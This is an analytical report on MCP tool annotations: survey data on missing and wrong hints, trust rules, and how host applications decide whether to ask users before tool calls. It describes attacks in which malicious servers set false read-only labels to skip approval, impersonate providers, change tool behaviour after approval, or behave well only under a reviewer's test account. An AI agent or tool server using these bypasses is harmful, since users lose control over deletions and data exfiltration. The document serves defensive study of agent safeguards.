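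Only 195 servers started. Of the rest, 150 failed to complete the opening handshake, 53 needed credentials, and two packages were unavailable. One of the 195 offered no tools. The other 194 offered 2,766 tools, of which 1,626 (58.8%) had no annotations. When Afsar had previously run the same test on 24 hand-picked reference and popular servers, 41.5% of the tools had no annotations.

Of the 194 servers sampled, 72 annotated every tool and 122 annotated none, which suggests that most developers decide about annotations once for the whole server. Partly annotated servers may still exist, but Afsar gives 1.53% as the upper bound on their share at 95% confidence. If a share *p* of servers were partly annotated, the probability of finding none in a sample of 194 would be (1 − *p*)^194, which falls to 5% when *p* is 1.53%. An earlier, unreleased run found four such servers among 214, and Afsar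 reports the discrepancy without explaining it.

Tools on the same server are annotated or unannotated together, so the sample of 2,766 tools is closer to 194 independent observations. Of the servers sampled, 63% had no annotations. Allowing for ordinary sampling error, the true share among servers like those sampled is between about 56% and 70%. The share of unannotated tools is even less certain. One server offers 300 tools, almost 11% of the total, so the result depends noticeably on whether its developer added annotations.

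### A census of remote servers

Trofimov and Novikov covered the remote servers that Afsar left out, which hosts reach over the internet. Their copy of the registry, from 27 July 2026, contains 18,688 distinct servers, of which 9,234 have a remote address. They sent each of these 9,234 an anonymous request for its list of tools. At least one tool came back from 4,838 servers, and connections to nearly all the others failed.

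The responding servers offered 98,291 tools. Of these, 74.0% carried at least one of the four hints and 61.7% carried all four. But one publisher, registered as `io.github.pipeworx-io`, supplied 1,274 of the servers and 44,227 (45.0%) of the tools, and all of its tools carried all four hints. Without this publisher, 52.8% of tools carried at least one hint and 30.3% carried all four.

| | Afsar | Trofimov and Novikov, all servers | Trofimov and Novikov, without the largest publisher |
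|---|---|---|---|
| Type of server | local, from npm | remote | remote |
| Servers with tools | 194 | 4,838 | 3,564 |
| Tools | 2,766 | 98,291 | 54,064 |
| Tools with at least one hint | 41.2% | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| Tools with no hint | 58.8% | 26.0% | 47.2% |

The last column better reflects how developers of remote servers behave, because the middle column counts one publisher's practice 44,227 times. None of the columns shows what a typical user encounters, because they all give an unused tool the same weight as one with a million users.

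### Why the shares differ

The share of tools with at least one hint is 33 percentage points higher in the remote census than in the local sample. Removing the largest publisher reduces the gap to about 12 points. Some of the remaining gap could be chance, given how much a single large server can change Afsar's result.

The rest may reflect a real difference between local and remote servers. Developers who want to offer a remote server as a ChatGPT app must submit it to OpenAI, whose form rejects tools without hints. *MCP submission blocked*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the error message, which requires each tool to set the read-only, open-world and destructive hints to true or false. The registry has no such requirement, as Afsar's 122 servers without annotations show.

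The two studies also differed in how they handled servers that need a login. Afsar excluded local servers that wouldn't start without credentials. Trofimov and Novikov also queried remote servers that declare a login requirement, and no server that responded refused to list its tools for lack of a login. Many servers that need a login belong to commercial services, which may have more reason to annotate their tools.

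Both sets of figures apply only to the summer of 2026. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of 21,643 MCP servers, found that half of the servers with more than one version had changed what they advertise.

### Hints that nobody chose

A hint in a tool's definition doesn't prove that a developer considered that tool individually. In the remote census, 39.9% of all tools have the same four values: read-only, not destructive, idempotent and open-world. Without the largest publisher, only 7.3% do. So about four fifths of that publisher's tools, some 35,000, have these same values, a combination Trofimov and Novikov call the publisher's template. The values may well be correct, for example if the tools only look things up on the web, but it is unlikely that a developer chose them separately for each tool.

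Software frameworks can also supply annotation values. According to Zitnik Lab's *Source code for tooluniverse.tool_defaults*, the ToolUniverse framework starts from a general default. Settings for the tool's type can override it, followed by settings for its category and then for the individual tool. For database queries, `readOnlyHint` defaults to true, which is a reasonable guess for most queries but wrong for a query tool that can also write, unless someone overrides it.

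A host maker's rules can also lead to meaningless hints. OpenAI's form requires a value for `destructiveHint` even on read-only tools, where `false` adds no information, however carefully the developer justifies it. OpenAI does require developers to justify each hint based on the tool's actual behaviour, according to a rejection notice quoted in another forum post, *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*.

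Many developers distinguish between their tools. Among servers with several tools and at least one hint, 76.7% use more than one combination of hint values. The distinctions are fairly coarse, since on the median server that sends hints, the most common combination covers 79.4% of the tools. Trofimov and Novikov don't draw conclusions about what any developer intended.

### Few tools are declared destructive

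`destructiveHint` appears on 65.8% of the tools in the remote census. Most of these tools are also marked read-only (52.8% of all tools, or 26.0% without the largest publisher), so the hint doesn't apply to them. It applies to the other 12.9% (the figures are rounded). The hint is true on 3.1% of all tools, which marks them as destructive, and false on the remaining 10% or so, which marks them as only adding things.

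Excluding the largest publisher hardly changes the results of the last two steps. The hint then applies to 11.7% of tools and marks 3.2% as destructive.

The share of tools that are destructive may be higher than the roughly 3% labelled that way, because another 26.0% have no annotations. A host that follows MCP's defaults must treat at least 29% of all tools as possibly destructive, or at least 50% if the largest publisher is excluded. In both cases, most of these tools count as possibly destructive because a label is missing, and the host can't tell from the annotations which of them delete anything.

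Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, had two language models read the code in 40 randomly chosen repositories of registry servers and classify every tool. After a third model settled disagreements, 319 of the 1,519 tools, or 21%, counted as destructive. The comparison with 3% is rough, because these servers come from public code repositories and the researchers also count sending messages, moving money and running arbitrary commands as destructive. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that many destructive tools lack a destructive label.

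### How often annotations are wrong

Missing annotations and wrong ones should be counted separately. If a `delete_note` tool has no annotations, the defaults lead a host to treat it with caution, but if its developer has set `readOnlyHint` to true, by accident or on purpose, the host may run it without asking the user.

Yao and colleagues estimate that 70% of destructive tools in the population they sampled have neither a destructive label nor a confirmation step on the server. The 95% interval is wide, from 43% to 88%, because the estimate depends heavily on a few repositories. For labels, the researchers checked only whether the server declared the tool destructive, so the 70% includes tools with false labels as well as tools with none. Another 20% have the destructive label but no confirmation step.

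The closest thing to an error rate comes from a simulation in the same study. Yao and colleagues paired each of 269 tools that their language models had classified as destructive with 41 open-source hosts, and assumed that every host asks for approval unless a tool is marked read-only or non-destructive. In 5.4% of the pairs, the tool would still have run without approval. Since all hosts behave alike in this scenario, about one in twenty of these tools is marked read-only or non-destructive and has no confirmation on the server.

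This figure is probably too low for destructive tools in general. The researchers found candidates with a program that looks for signs of danger, such as a verb like "delete" in the name or a `destructiveHint` set to true, so correctly labelled tools were more likely to get into the sample. When they added destructive tools that the program had missed, the share rose to at least 10.6%. This is a minimum because they assumed that any tool the program hadn't found at all had no annotations. The count also excludes mislabelled tools whose servers ask the user for confirmation.

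Some of these labels, however, are correct under MCP's own definition. For example, `destructiveHint: false` is correct for `send_email`, but Yao and colleagues count such a tool as destructive. The language models were also somewhat too strict. Two people checked 60 of the classified tools and were sure whether 56 of them were destructive. They disagreed with the models on five, each time because they considered the action reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. The 5.4% and 10.6% are therefore better read as the share of risky tools that a label-based rule would let through than as the share of developers' labels that are false.

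### Descriptions that don't match the code

*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a related kind of statement, the tool's description in ordinary language, matched the tool's code. The researchers collected 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python, and 17,030 of the tools had a description they could compare with code. Their program asked a language model whether the two were consistent, then whether they were inconsistent, and had the model arbitrate when its answers contradicted each other.

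It found a mismatch in 1,907 tools, or 11.2% of those it compared. The most common problem was a description that overstated what the code did, which is inconvenient but usually not dangerous. About a quarter of the mismatches, or about 2.8% of the compared tools, were side effects that the description left out. In one illustration, a weather tool also saves the city to the user's history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. If its developer relied on the description and marked the tool as read-only, the label would be wrong, at least on a strict reading. Other undeclared side effects, such as heavy processor use, wouldn't contradict a read-only label.

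The true rate of mismatches may be a little higher. Shi and colleagues checked 400 of their program's results by hand, 200 marked inconsistent and 200 marked consistent. They found eight false alarms in the first group and five missed mismatches in the second. Because the program marked nearly eight times as many tools consistent as inconsistent, missed mismatches would outnumber false alarms across all the compared tools. Applying both error rates to the full set gives a mismatch rate of roughly 13%.

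These results don't measure how often annotations are wrong, because the researchers didn't examine the hints. A developer who lets a description go out of date may neglect the hints too, but a true-or-false value for "changes something" is easier to keep correct than a paragraph of text.

### What remains unmeasured

When developers submit apps, OpenAI's reviewers check the tool labels against what the tools do. Its guidelines call incorrect or missing labels "a common cause of rejection", but they don't give a number or separate incorrect labels from missing ones. Even a published rejection rate would describe apps before developers corrected them.

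No study appears to have measured what share of all declared hints is false. The figures from Yao and colleagues cover only destructive tools whose labels make them look safe, so they don't show how often developers label harmless tools as destructive, which would cause unnecessary confirmation prompts. No one has reported how often `idempotentHint` or `openWorldHint` disagrees with a tool's behaviour either. This gap is serious for `idempotentHint` because a false value could lead to duplicate payments.

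Trofimov and Novikov write that comparing declarations with behaviour requires analysing implementations, and they point to *A Large-Scale Dataset of MCP Implementations on GitHub* (Toeppe, Barrak and Ksontini, 2026). The dataset covers 2,297 verified MCP projects and includes their change histories, but it doesn't record annotations, so researchers would first have to extract them from the code. They would also miss remote servers whose code is private. For those, they would have to call the tools on test accounts and check what changed.

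## Why annotations from untrusted servers cannot be relied on

Nobody has measured how many hints are false, so a host that receives `readOnlyHint: true` needs some other reason to believe it. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* page says that clients "MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers". This rule is as old as the hints. Glama (2025), a directory of MCP servers, keeps a copy of the March 2025 specification, which already calls annotations untrusted unless a trusted server supplied them. The current wording dates from the Model Context Protocol revision of June 2025 and is unchanged in the revision of November 2025.

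MCP recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to refuse tool calls, so a host may skip the approval prompt if its developers have a good reason. An annotation from an untrusted server can't be that reason, because MCP requires clients to treat such annotations as untrusted.

However, the maintainers don't define a trusted server. A host that treats every installed server as trusted can follow the rule and still accept every annotation it receives. The Model Context Protocol working group on tool annotations still lists the relation between annotations and trust as an open question.

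### The dispute over the original proposal

Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, raised the problem while reviewing the proposal for annotations. He thought the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered how a client would use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, "even `title`", and especially those that describe how a tool operates.

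The Model Context Protocol maintainers describe the outcome in their March 2026 post. They called every annotation a hint, required clients to distrust hints by default, and let each client's developers decide how much to rely on hints from a given server. As written, this is milder than Hosmer's position, but it has nearly the same effect for a host that applies the schema's default values.

### What an unverified label can change

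Because the defaults already assume the worst, a host that applies them learns nothing from an explicit cautious value, such as `destructiveHint: true`. Any other value makes the host less careful:

- `readOnlyHint: true` can remove the approval prompt.
- `destructiveHint: false` can remove a warning.
- `idempotentHint: true` can allow the host to repeat a call automatically.
- `openWorldHint: false` can lead the host to check the tool's output less closely.

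A host therefore cannot safely benefit from an unverified label, because it should already assume the cautious values, and the reassuring ones help only if it believes them. The maintainers make this argument for `readOnlyHint`, which they say "isn't actionable" when it comes from an untrusted server.

They treat `title` as an exception, because the worst result is a bad display name. That is true in a list of tools, but in an approval prompt, a user who reads only the title may approve a deletion if a server gives `delete_note` the title "Search notes". In a comment in the TypeScript development kit's *ToolAnnotationsSchema*, the Model Context Protocol maintainers do include `title` among the properties that may not describe a tool faithfully.

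A host can also use an unverified label to make a warning clearer. Someone running a malicious server has little reason to make a tool look more dangerous than it is, so `destructiveHint: true` is easier to believe than `destructiveHint: false`. A host that was already going to ask for confirmation can then write "this tool deletes data" instead of "this tool may change data". If the label is wrong, the user sees an unnecessary warning, which does little harm unless it happens so often that users stop reading. According to the comment in the development kit, clients should never make "tool use decisions" based on hints from untrusted servers. Read literally, that might rule out even adding a prompt, although the danger comes from skipping prompts.

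The last exception is a host that ignores the defaults. MCPProxy's *Deep Dive* (2026) describes a program that sits between hosts and servers and sorts tools into read, write and destructive classes. The program puts a tool without annotations in the write class, although MCP's defaults make such a tool potentially destructive. An explicit `destructiveHint: true` therefore adds protection by moving the tool into the stricter destructive class, but a false `readOnlyHint: true` moves it into the laxer read class.

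### What an approval prompt is worth

Even a correct label doesn't settle whether a host should ask, because a prompt costs the user time. As a rough rule, skipping it pays only if

(chance the call is harmful) × (chance the user would catch it) × (loss) < cost of asking.

As an invented example, suppose a harmful call costs the user €500, the user catches half of all harmful calls when asked, and reading a prompt takes ten seconds of the user's time, worth 5 cents. On average, a prompt then saves €250 times the chance that the call is harmful, which is more than 5 cents if more than one call in 5,000 is harmful.

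A company that runs its own `list_notes` tool might know from its logs that one call in 100,000 causes harm. A confirmation prompt would save a quarter of a cent on average but cost 5 cents, so the company's host should skip it.

A host has no track record for a stranger's server. The server's author chooses the tool annotations, and an author who wants to avoid the confirmation prompt will set `readOnlyHint: true`, so the label is not reliable evidence that a tool is harmless. Suppose that one tool in 1,000 is malicious, and that all the malicious tools and half of the honest ones have this label. Of 100,000 tools, 100 malicious and 49,950 honest ones would have it. About one labelled tool in 500 would then be malicious, twice the share among all tools.

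Among honestly labeled tools, the label indicates a lower risk of accidents. Whether it is reassuring overall depends on how many tool authors lie, which nobody knows. Past figures on lying wouldn't settle this, because attackers gain more from the label as more hosts skip the confirmation prompt for tools that carry it.

The chance that the user catches a harmful call also depends on the server. A malicious server can make the title, name and arguments in the prompt look harmless. If one call in 500 is harmful and the user would catch only one in 100 of those, the prompt saves 1 cent on average and costs 5. By the formula, the client should then skip the prompt, even though the call is no safer than before. The prompt does little against such a server, and not connecting the server or limiting what it can reach protects the user better.

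### Lies, mistakes and later changes

A malicious server can mark a tool as read-only and still use it to delete files, and it can return false results. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) describes an attacker who copies the name, description and argument schema of a legitimate document scanner called "SecureDocs Scanner" and claims to be the same provider. The copy sends every document to the attacker and reports that it found no personal data, and nothing in the messages between host and server reveals the theft.

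An honest developer can mislabel a tool by overlooking a side effect or copying a template. Because nobody tailors these errors to exploit the host's rules, researchers can estimate how common they are, as Yao and colleagues did for destructive tools. An approval prompt also works much better against these errors than against deliberate mislabeling. If a developer accidentally marks a tool named `delete_note` as read-only, the user can still see the name and refuse the call. The host could also detect the contradiction and prompt the user because of it.

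A label can also be correct when the user approves the tool and become false later. Bhatt and colleagues call this a rug pull when the change is malicious. In their example, a user approves a "Daily Wallpaper" tool that downloads pictures and changes the desktop background. Weeks later, the provider alters the code on the server so that the tool also searches the user's documents for financial keywords and uploads what it finds. The tool keeps its name and version number, so the host doesn't ask the user to approve it again.

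Sometimes the definition changes as well, for instance when a server switches a tool's `readOnlyHint` from false to true. MCP allows this. The *Tools* page of the Model Context Protocol says that a server's set of tools MAY change over time, and that a server that has declared support for change notices SHOULD send one to subscribed clients. The notice doesn't describe the change, so the client requests the whole list again. In the maintainers' diagram of this exchange, the client receives the updated tools without any step for the user.

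A dishonest server can leave the notice out, so a host that wants to detect changes has to store the definitions the user approved and compare every new list with them. This takes little computation, but asking the user to approve every change would interrupt them for many harmless ones, since honest developers revise their tools too. A host could ask again only when a hint becomes more reassuring or when the description or arguments change substantially. The comparison can't detect the change to the wallpaper tool, because its definition stayed the same.

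### Trust through installation or ownership

The Model Context Protocol maintainers report that clients generally trust any server the user has installed and make no further distinctions. But a user who installs a server for what it offers may never have looked at its tool annotations. The user may also have installed an imitation. The maintainers warn that server names are not guaranteed to be unique and that clients SHOULD NOT rely on them to tell servers apart.

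Common ownership is a much better reason for trust. If a company runs both the host and the servers, its server developers have little motive to deceive the host, and the company can read the code and control when it changes. The maintainers write that a host can base policy on annotations from such internal servers, while those from a random server on the internet are "informational at best". Employees still make mistakes, and an attacker may break into an internal server, but the company can investigate and correct both. Most people who connect an assistant to their mail or calendar can't rely on common ownership, because they don't run the server themselves.

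### What directory reviewers check

Users who don't run their own servers can choose from a directory whose operator has checked the entries. Anthropic and OpenAI each have one, with rules on annotations. Anthropic calls a listed server a connector, while OpenAI distributes servers as parts of plugins.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Required hints | a title, and `readOnlyHint` or `destructiveHint` as applicable | `readOnlyHint`, `destructiveHint` and `openWorldHint`, with an explanation |
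| Checks before listing | an automatic scan for every server, and a functional test of each tool only in "Verified" review | an automatic scan, then a review with a test account and test cases |
| Changes to tools after listing | no resubmission | daily scans, with the approved definition in use until an update passes |

Anthropic enforces some rules that make labels more accurate. In its review criteria, Anthropic says it rejects any tool that combines safe web requests, such as GET, with ones that can change data, such as POST or DELETE. The developer must split such a tool, so that each part can have its own label. Anthropic also says that its submission portal flags tools without a title or hints, and that the developer must confirm they have run every tool.

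These checks are better at finding missing hints than false ones. Anthropic's *What is MCP?* attributes 30% of rejections to missing annotations and calls them the top issue. Its sample definition puts `readOnlyHint` beside the tool's name, but in MCP it belongs inside the `annotations` field, so a developer who copied the sample literally would still have an unannotated tool.

By default, a server that passes the automatic scan appears in the directory as a "Community" connector. Anthropic may select very useful connectors for the slower Verified review, in which reviewers test each tool, but it tells users that even this review "isn't a security audit". Testing whether a tool works can miss a side effect that nobody was looking for. A connector's tools run the same way under either label, and in Claude the hints help determine which tools can run without confirmation for each call. A read-only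 hint can therefore remove the confirmation prompt even if nobody has checked the hint against the tool's behaviour.

The Anthropic directory policy also requires a tool's description to precisely match what the tool does, and in the directory terms the developer warrants that the software complies with that policy. This gives Anthropic contractual grounds to act against a false description once someone has discovered it.

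OpenAI's reviewers receive more material, because *Upload and submit your plugin* asks for five test cases in which the plugin should work, three in which it should not act, and a video of the tests. This material and the justification OpenAI requires for each hint should catch many honest mistakes. A dishonest developer is harder to catch, because the developer writes the test cases and supplies the test account, and the server could behave well whenever it recognizes that account.

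The two companies differ most in how they handle changes after publication. OpenAI scans published servers every day and evaluates each changed tool separately. If it holds an update back, ChatGPT keeps using the approved definition, and new tools stay unavailable until they pass. OpenAI previously required a new review for every change. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, jbrodriguez asked why ChatGPT still showed a tool's old description. Someone signing as "Mark G." replied that published metadata is a "reviewed snapshot" and that the developer had to submit a new version.

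According to Anthropic, a developer can change the tools of a server listed in its directory by deploying the change, without resubmitting anything, but changing the server's display name requires a new review. An earlier version of this guidance, *Manage your listing after publishing*, added that there was no scheduled re-review and that Claude would pick up the changed tools on its next connection. The directory policy does mention "ongoing reviews", so Anthropic may still re-examine a server at other times.

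If a listed notes server relabelled `delete_note` as read-only, OpenAI's procedure would keep the old label in use until the new one had passed its checks. Anthropic's published guidance suggests that Claude could receive the new label without review. This difference disappears if the server changes only its code and leaves the label alone. OpenAI describes its daily scans as checks on tool metadata, so they would probably miss the change.

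### Signed definitions

Bhatt and colleagues propose the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), an extension to MCP that would let hosts detect imitations and changed definitions. The provider signs each tool's definition with a private key. The signature covers the name, description, argument and output schemas, version number and required permissions. The client checks the signature with the provider's public key, which might come with the host application or from a trusted registry. An attacker who copies the definition of the tool "SecureDocs Scanner" can't produce the real provider's signature without the private key.

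When the user approves a tool, the client stores the version number and a hash, a short digest that changes if anything in the definition changes. At later encounters it proceeds as follows:

- If the version and hash are the same, it accepts the tool without asking.
- If the version is the same but the hash differs, it records possible tampering and asks the user to approve the tool again.
- If the version is newer, it asks for approval of the new version.
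- If the version is older, it logs a warning, and the host's policy determines whether to allow or block the tool.

A signature proves who issued a tool definition and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't prove that the definition is true. A provider can sign `readOnlyHint: true` for a tool that deletes files. The signature would at least make it hard for the provider to deny responsibility.

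ETDI also does less against rug pulls than Bhatt and colleagues suggest. To reveal changes in a server's behavior that leave the tool's definition otherwise the same, they propose adding a hash of the server's API contract, a formal description of the requests it accepts and the replies it gives. If the contract changes, so does the hash, and the user has to approve the tool again. But the wallpaper tool can start uploading documents while accepting the same requests and giving the same replies. A malicious provider could also change the contract and keep the old hash. ETDI therefore protects users mainly against outsiders who impersonate a provider or alter its definitions, and much less against the provider itself.

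### Independent classification

Someone other than the server's author can also determine what a tool does. PolicyLayer's *What are MCP Tool Annotations?* argues that independent classification is necessary because servers report their own labels. PolicyLayer sells a service that MCP traffic passes through, so it has a commercial interest in this view, but the reasoning is sound. However, a classifier that looks only at names and descriptions still depends on what the server declares, so it will misclassify a harmful tool that the server describes in harmless terms.

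Reading the code is more reliable. Yao and colleagues used language models for this, and their human reviewers agreed with most of the classifications. The result applies only to the version examined, so the host must make sure it runs that version. The host can do this for a local package with a fixed version and hash. With a remote server, the user can't normally see which code is running, even if the developer has published its code.

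Independent results can also make unreliable hints more useful. The Model Context Protocol maintainers suggest checking hints against other signals in a policy engine, a program that applies an organization's rules to each call. The engine might skip the confirmation prompt only if the server marks a tool as read-only and an independent classification agrees, so a false hint alone would not be enough to skip it.

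### Restrictions that work whatever the label

These methods help a host decide what to believe about a tool. A user can also restrict what the tool can do, so that a false label matters less. The maintainers recommend this for anything that needs a guarantee. For example, they recommend using network controls or sandboxing, "not a boolean hint", to ensure that a tool can't send data out.

One such restriction is a read-only credential. If a server queries a company's database through a read-only account and receives a `run_sql` call with a statement that deletes a table, the database refuses the statement, whatever label the tool has. The check has to happen outside the server. MCP lets a server offer only the tools that the user's permissions allow, but a dishonest server could ignore that restriction. A read-only credential doesn't protect secrets, because a server that can read customer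 records can copy them elsewhere.

GitHub's MCP server has a read-only mode that limits it to tools that only read. The maintainers wrote in March 2026 that about 17% of users had enabled it. They described it as the closest existing equivalent to letting users filter tools by their annotations, which no MCP client offered at the time. Users still have to trust GitHub, because its own server applies the mode. The mode mainly protects against model mistakes and prompt injection, since the model has no tool for changing a repository through that server. Combining it with a read-only GitHub access token also protects against errors in the server.

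Users can run a local server in a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses it can reach. A notes server in a sandbox with access to one folder and no network connection can't upload tax records from another folder, even if its developer wrote it to do so. According to the maintainers, developers of autonomous agents tend to rely on sandboxing and regard confirmations as friction, while companies that adopt MCP want more annotations than now exist.

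A sandbox on the user's machine can't contain a remote server. It also has to allow whatever a tool needs for its normal work. The notes server must be able to write to the notes folder, so it can delete every note there, and an email server must be able to send email. Backups can limit the damage from a deletion, but they can't recall a message sent to the wrong person, so the host still has to decide whether to ask the user before it sends the call.

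## How host applications decide whether to ask

MCP lets each host decide whether a tool call needs the user's approval. Some hosts ask before every call to an outside server, some ask only if the tool's annotations suggest a risk, and many never ask unless someone changes a setting. These procedures are easier to compare as versions of one algorithm.

### The decision step by step

After the model requests a tool call, a host can go through five steps:

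1. Is the tool enabled? If the user or an administrator has switched off the tool or its server, the host refuses the call.
2. Does a stored permission or rule cover the call? If the user chose "always allow" last week, the host runs the call without a prompt. If a rule forbids the call, the host refuses it.
3. Does a rule based on annotations apply? The host might, for instance, run any tool marked as read-only.
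4. Does a classifier decide? The host can pass the call to a program, usually a second language model, that judges the risk.
5. If nothing has settled the matter by now, the host follows its default and either shows an approval prompt or runs the call.

Many hosts have only some of these steps. Suppose a user has just installed a host and connected a notes server whose `delete_note` tool has no annotations. There is no stored permission yet, and if the host has no classifier, the outcome depends on step 5. Gemini CLI would ask the user, while Cline would delete the note without asking.

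The order of the steps also matters. In VS Code, a user can set a rule that always requires approval for a certain terminal command. But according to VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions*, the software that runs Copilot sessions can approve read-only or sandboxed commands before it evaluates such rules, so the user's rule has no effect on those commands.

An administrator can carry out the first step outside the host. For example, the policies in Google Cloud's *Control MCP use with Identity and Access Management* can give one user access to a single tool that lists virtual machines. Vaughan's *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* describes a similar control inside a host. In Codex CLI, setting `destructive_enabled = false` for an app disables every tool that the app labels as destructive. This still depends on the label, so a `delete_note` tool that its developer marked as non-destructive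 would stay available.

### The rules of individual hosts

By default, Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal, asks the user before ordinary MCP calls, regardless of the tool's annotations. Yao and colleagues found this by tracing tool calls through the source code of 41 open-source hosts. Users can change this behaviour with rules. According to Gemini CLI's *Policy engine*, each rule has conditions (such as the tool's name or arguments), a priority, and a decision to allow the call, deny it or ask the user. If several rules match, the one with the highest priority applies.

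Each rule also belongs to a tier, and the administrator's tier outranks the user's. In an example from *Policy engine*, an administrator's rule with priority 20 gets a final priority of 4.020, while a user's rule with priority 100 gets 3.100. The administrator's rule wins, so a company can require a confirmation prompt that its employees can't switch off.

VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, also asks by default, but Yao and colleagues found that it skips the prompt for tools marked as read-only and for servers that run in a sandbox. The exception for read-only tools is being phased out. VS Code can run an agent through different "harnesses". According to VS Code's *Integrate MCP servers with Copilot*, as of November 2026, `readOnlyHint` affects the prompt in the older Local harness, which Microsoft plans to remove in February 2027. For the Copilot harness that replaces it, the same page warns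 server developers not to assume that the hint bypasses approval. Whether VS Code asks there depends instead on permission levels, company policy and earlier approvals.

Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the terminal, relies on annotations much more. Yao and colleagues report that it asks unless a tool is either read-only and not destructive, or non-destructive and closed-world. Both exceptions require the tool to be non-destructive, so the rule can be written as

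skip the prompt if not destructive and (read-only or closed-world).

As of June 2026, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that a tool with a destructive annotation always needs approval, even if it is also marked as read-only. Under MCP's schema, the destructive hint has no meaning for a read-only tool, but asking for approval is a sensible response to contradictory annotations.

Codex CLI used to let a tool labelled both read-only and destructive run without approval. Its rule required approval only if the server had explicitly set `readOnlyHint` to false and had also set either the destructive or the open-world hint to true. The code change *fix(core): require approval for destructive MCP tool calls* replaced that rule. Both that rule and its replacement looked for explicit values, so a missing hint never triggered a prompt, although MCP's defaults make a missing hint a reason for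 caution. OpenAI has since changed the rule again.

In July 2026, Codex CLI added a stricter option called `writes`. According to the *Codex CLI v0.144.0 Release Guide* (Vaughan, 2026), this mode lets tools that declare only read operations run without approval and requires approval for tools that declare any kind of change.

Qwen Code started as a copy of Gemini CLI's code, but its developers replaced the confirmation prompt. In its standard AUTO mode, a language model judges each call. Yao and colleagues therefore put Qwen Code in its own category, separate from hosts that ask a person and hosts that run the call without asking.

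Agent SDKs, the software libraries from which developers build their own agents, leave approval to the developer. None of the 16 that Yao and colleagues examined asks for approval before an MCP call in its minimal documented setup, so an application built by following the shortest example has no approval step. Seven have an approval option that is off by default, five others let the developer insert a check before each call, and four offer neither. The SDKs don't ask by default because their makers can't know whether a developer will build a chat window or a script that runs at night.

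Many finished applications, including Goose, LibreChat and Open WebUI, don't ask by default either. A few have checks too narrow to cover `delete_note`. LobeHub, for example, asks only about blacklisted shell commands and paths to credential files.

### ChatGPT, Claude and Cursor

ChatGPT, Claude and Cursor are closed-source, so outsiders can't trace their decisions in the same way. According to Vaughan's *MCP readOnlyHint in Codex CLI* (2026), ChatGPT's developer mode labels each tool READ or WRITE based on `readOnlyHint`. It appears to follow MCP's defaults when a tool omits the hint. In *Quick Fix*, Taylor describes a server that only fetched articles. ChatGPT listed all its tools as write tools until Taylor added `readOnlyHint: true` and `openWorldHint: true`. The labels don't establish when ChatGPT asks for approval.

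Anthropic's directory guidance indicates that annotations affect approval in Claude. In *MCP plugin*, a developer who uses the Payload content management system says that claude.ai also groups tools by their hints. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also uses `readOnlyHint` to decide which tools can run in parallel. In its automatic mode, a second model assesses the risk of a call, so the label is only part of the decision.

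Cursor, an AI code editor, lets users list actions that may run without a prompt. GitLab's planning page *Duo should remember command/tool approvals* cites the lists in Cursor and Claude Code as a pattern to follow. It is unclear whether Cursor also considers annotations.

### Four tools under five rules

The table applies five of these rules to four invented tools. It assumes a fresh installation, a user at the screen and no stored permissions. The tools have the following annotations:

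- `list_notes` is correctly marked as read-only, non-destructive and closed-world.
- The first `delete_note` has no annotations.
- The second `delete_note` is wrongly marked as non-destructive and closed-world. It doesn't claim to be read-only.
- `send_email` is marked as non-destructive, which is correct under MCP's schema, and as open-world.

| Tool | Gemini CLI | VS Code, Local harness | Codex CLI | Qwen Code | Agent SDK, not configured |
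|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `list_notes` | asks | runs | runs | model decides | runs |
| `delete_note`, no annotations | asks | asks | asks | model decides | runs |
| `delete_note`, wrong annotations | asks | asks | runs | model decides | runs |
| `send_email` | asks | asks | asks | model decides | runs |

Two of the rules certainly allow the mislabelled `delete_note` to run without confirmation. The SDK runs every tool call without asking. Codex CLI runs this one because of the false label, and would have asked if the developer had left the annotations out.

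VS Code's Local harness asks for confirmation despite the error because it skips the prompt only for tools marked as read-only. Codex CLI's `writes` mode should also ask. If the developer had also set `readOnlyHint` to true, the Local harness would have run the call too, and only Gemini CLI would be certain to ask. Yao and colleagues note that skipping the prompt only for read-only tools catches false labels of this kind but leads to more prompts. The extra prompts would mostly be for tools such as `add_note`, which change something without destroying anything.

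Codex CLI asks the user before calling `send_email` only because the tool is open-world. If its developer reasoned that a mailbox is a private account and set `openWorldHint` to false, Codex CLI would send the email without asking.

### What "always allow" covers

Most people who use a host that asks will sooner or later tell it to stop asking about some tool. The permission they store has two dimensions: which calls it covers and how long it lasts. Snowflake's *Permission modes* has a typical set of options:

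- "Allow once" covers a single call.
- "Allow for session" covers later calls to the same tool in the same chat.
- "Always allow" means that the agent never asks about the tool again on that machine.

Permission to use a tool usually covers calls with any arguments. According to Vaughan, Codex CLI remembers an approval by storing the server, a connector number and the tool's name until the session ends, if the user tells it to. The coding agent Kilo Code likewise identifies an MCP tool by a name that includes its server, according to Kilo's *Auto-Approving Actions*. If a user allows `delete_note` after seeing a request to delete "old draft", this kind of permission also covers a later request to delete "tax records". For `run_sql`, approving a harmless SELECT statement would also approve a DROP statement that deletes a table.

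VS Code avoids this problem for terminal commands. Its agent runs all commands through one tool, so permission for the tool would cover every command. VS Code therefore stores permission for an exact command or for its first words, such as `npm run build`. If a line combines several commands, each needs permission. Gemini CLI's rules can also depend on a tool's arguments, so a user could in principle allow `run_sql` only for statements that begin with SELECT. Such patterns are easy to get wrong, for example by missing a second statement after a semicolon. VS Code calls its version "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary".

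Permissions can also be much broader than one tool. In VS Code, a single checkbox allows all the tools of an MCP server, so for the notes server it would allow both `list_notes` and `delete_note`. The Local harness can limit some approvals to one project, while the setting `chat.tools.global.autoApprove` turns off confirmation in every project. VS Code also separates permission to run a tool from permission to add its result to the model's context without review. This is useful for web searches, where the call is harmless but the result may contain a prompt injection.

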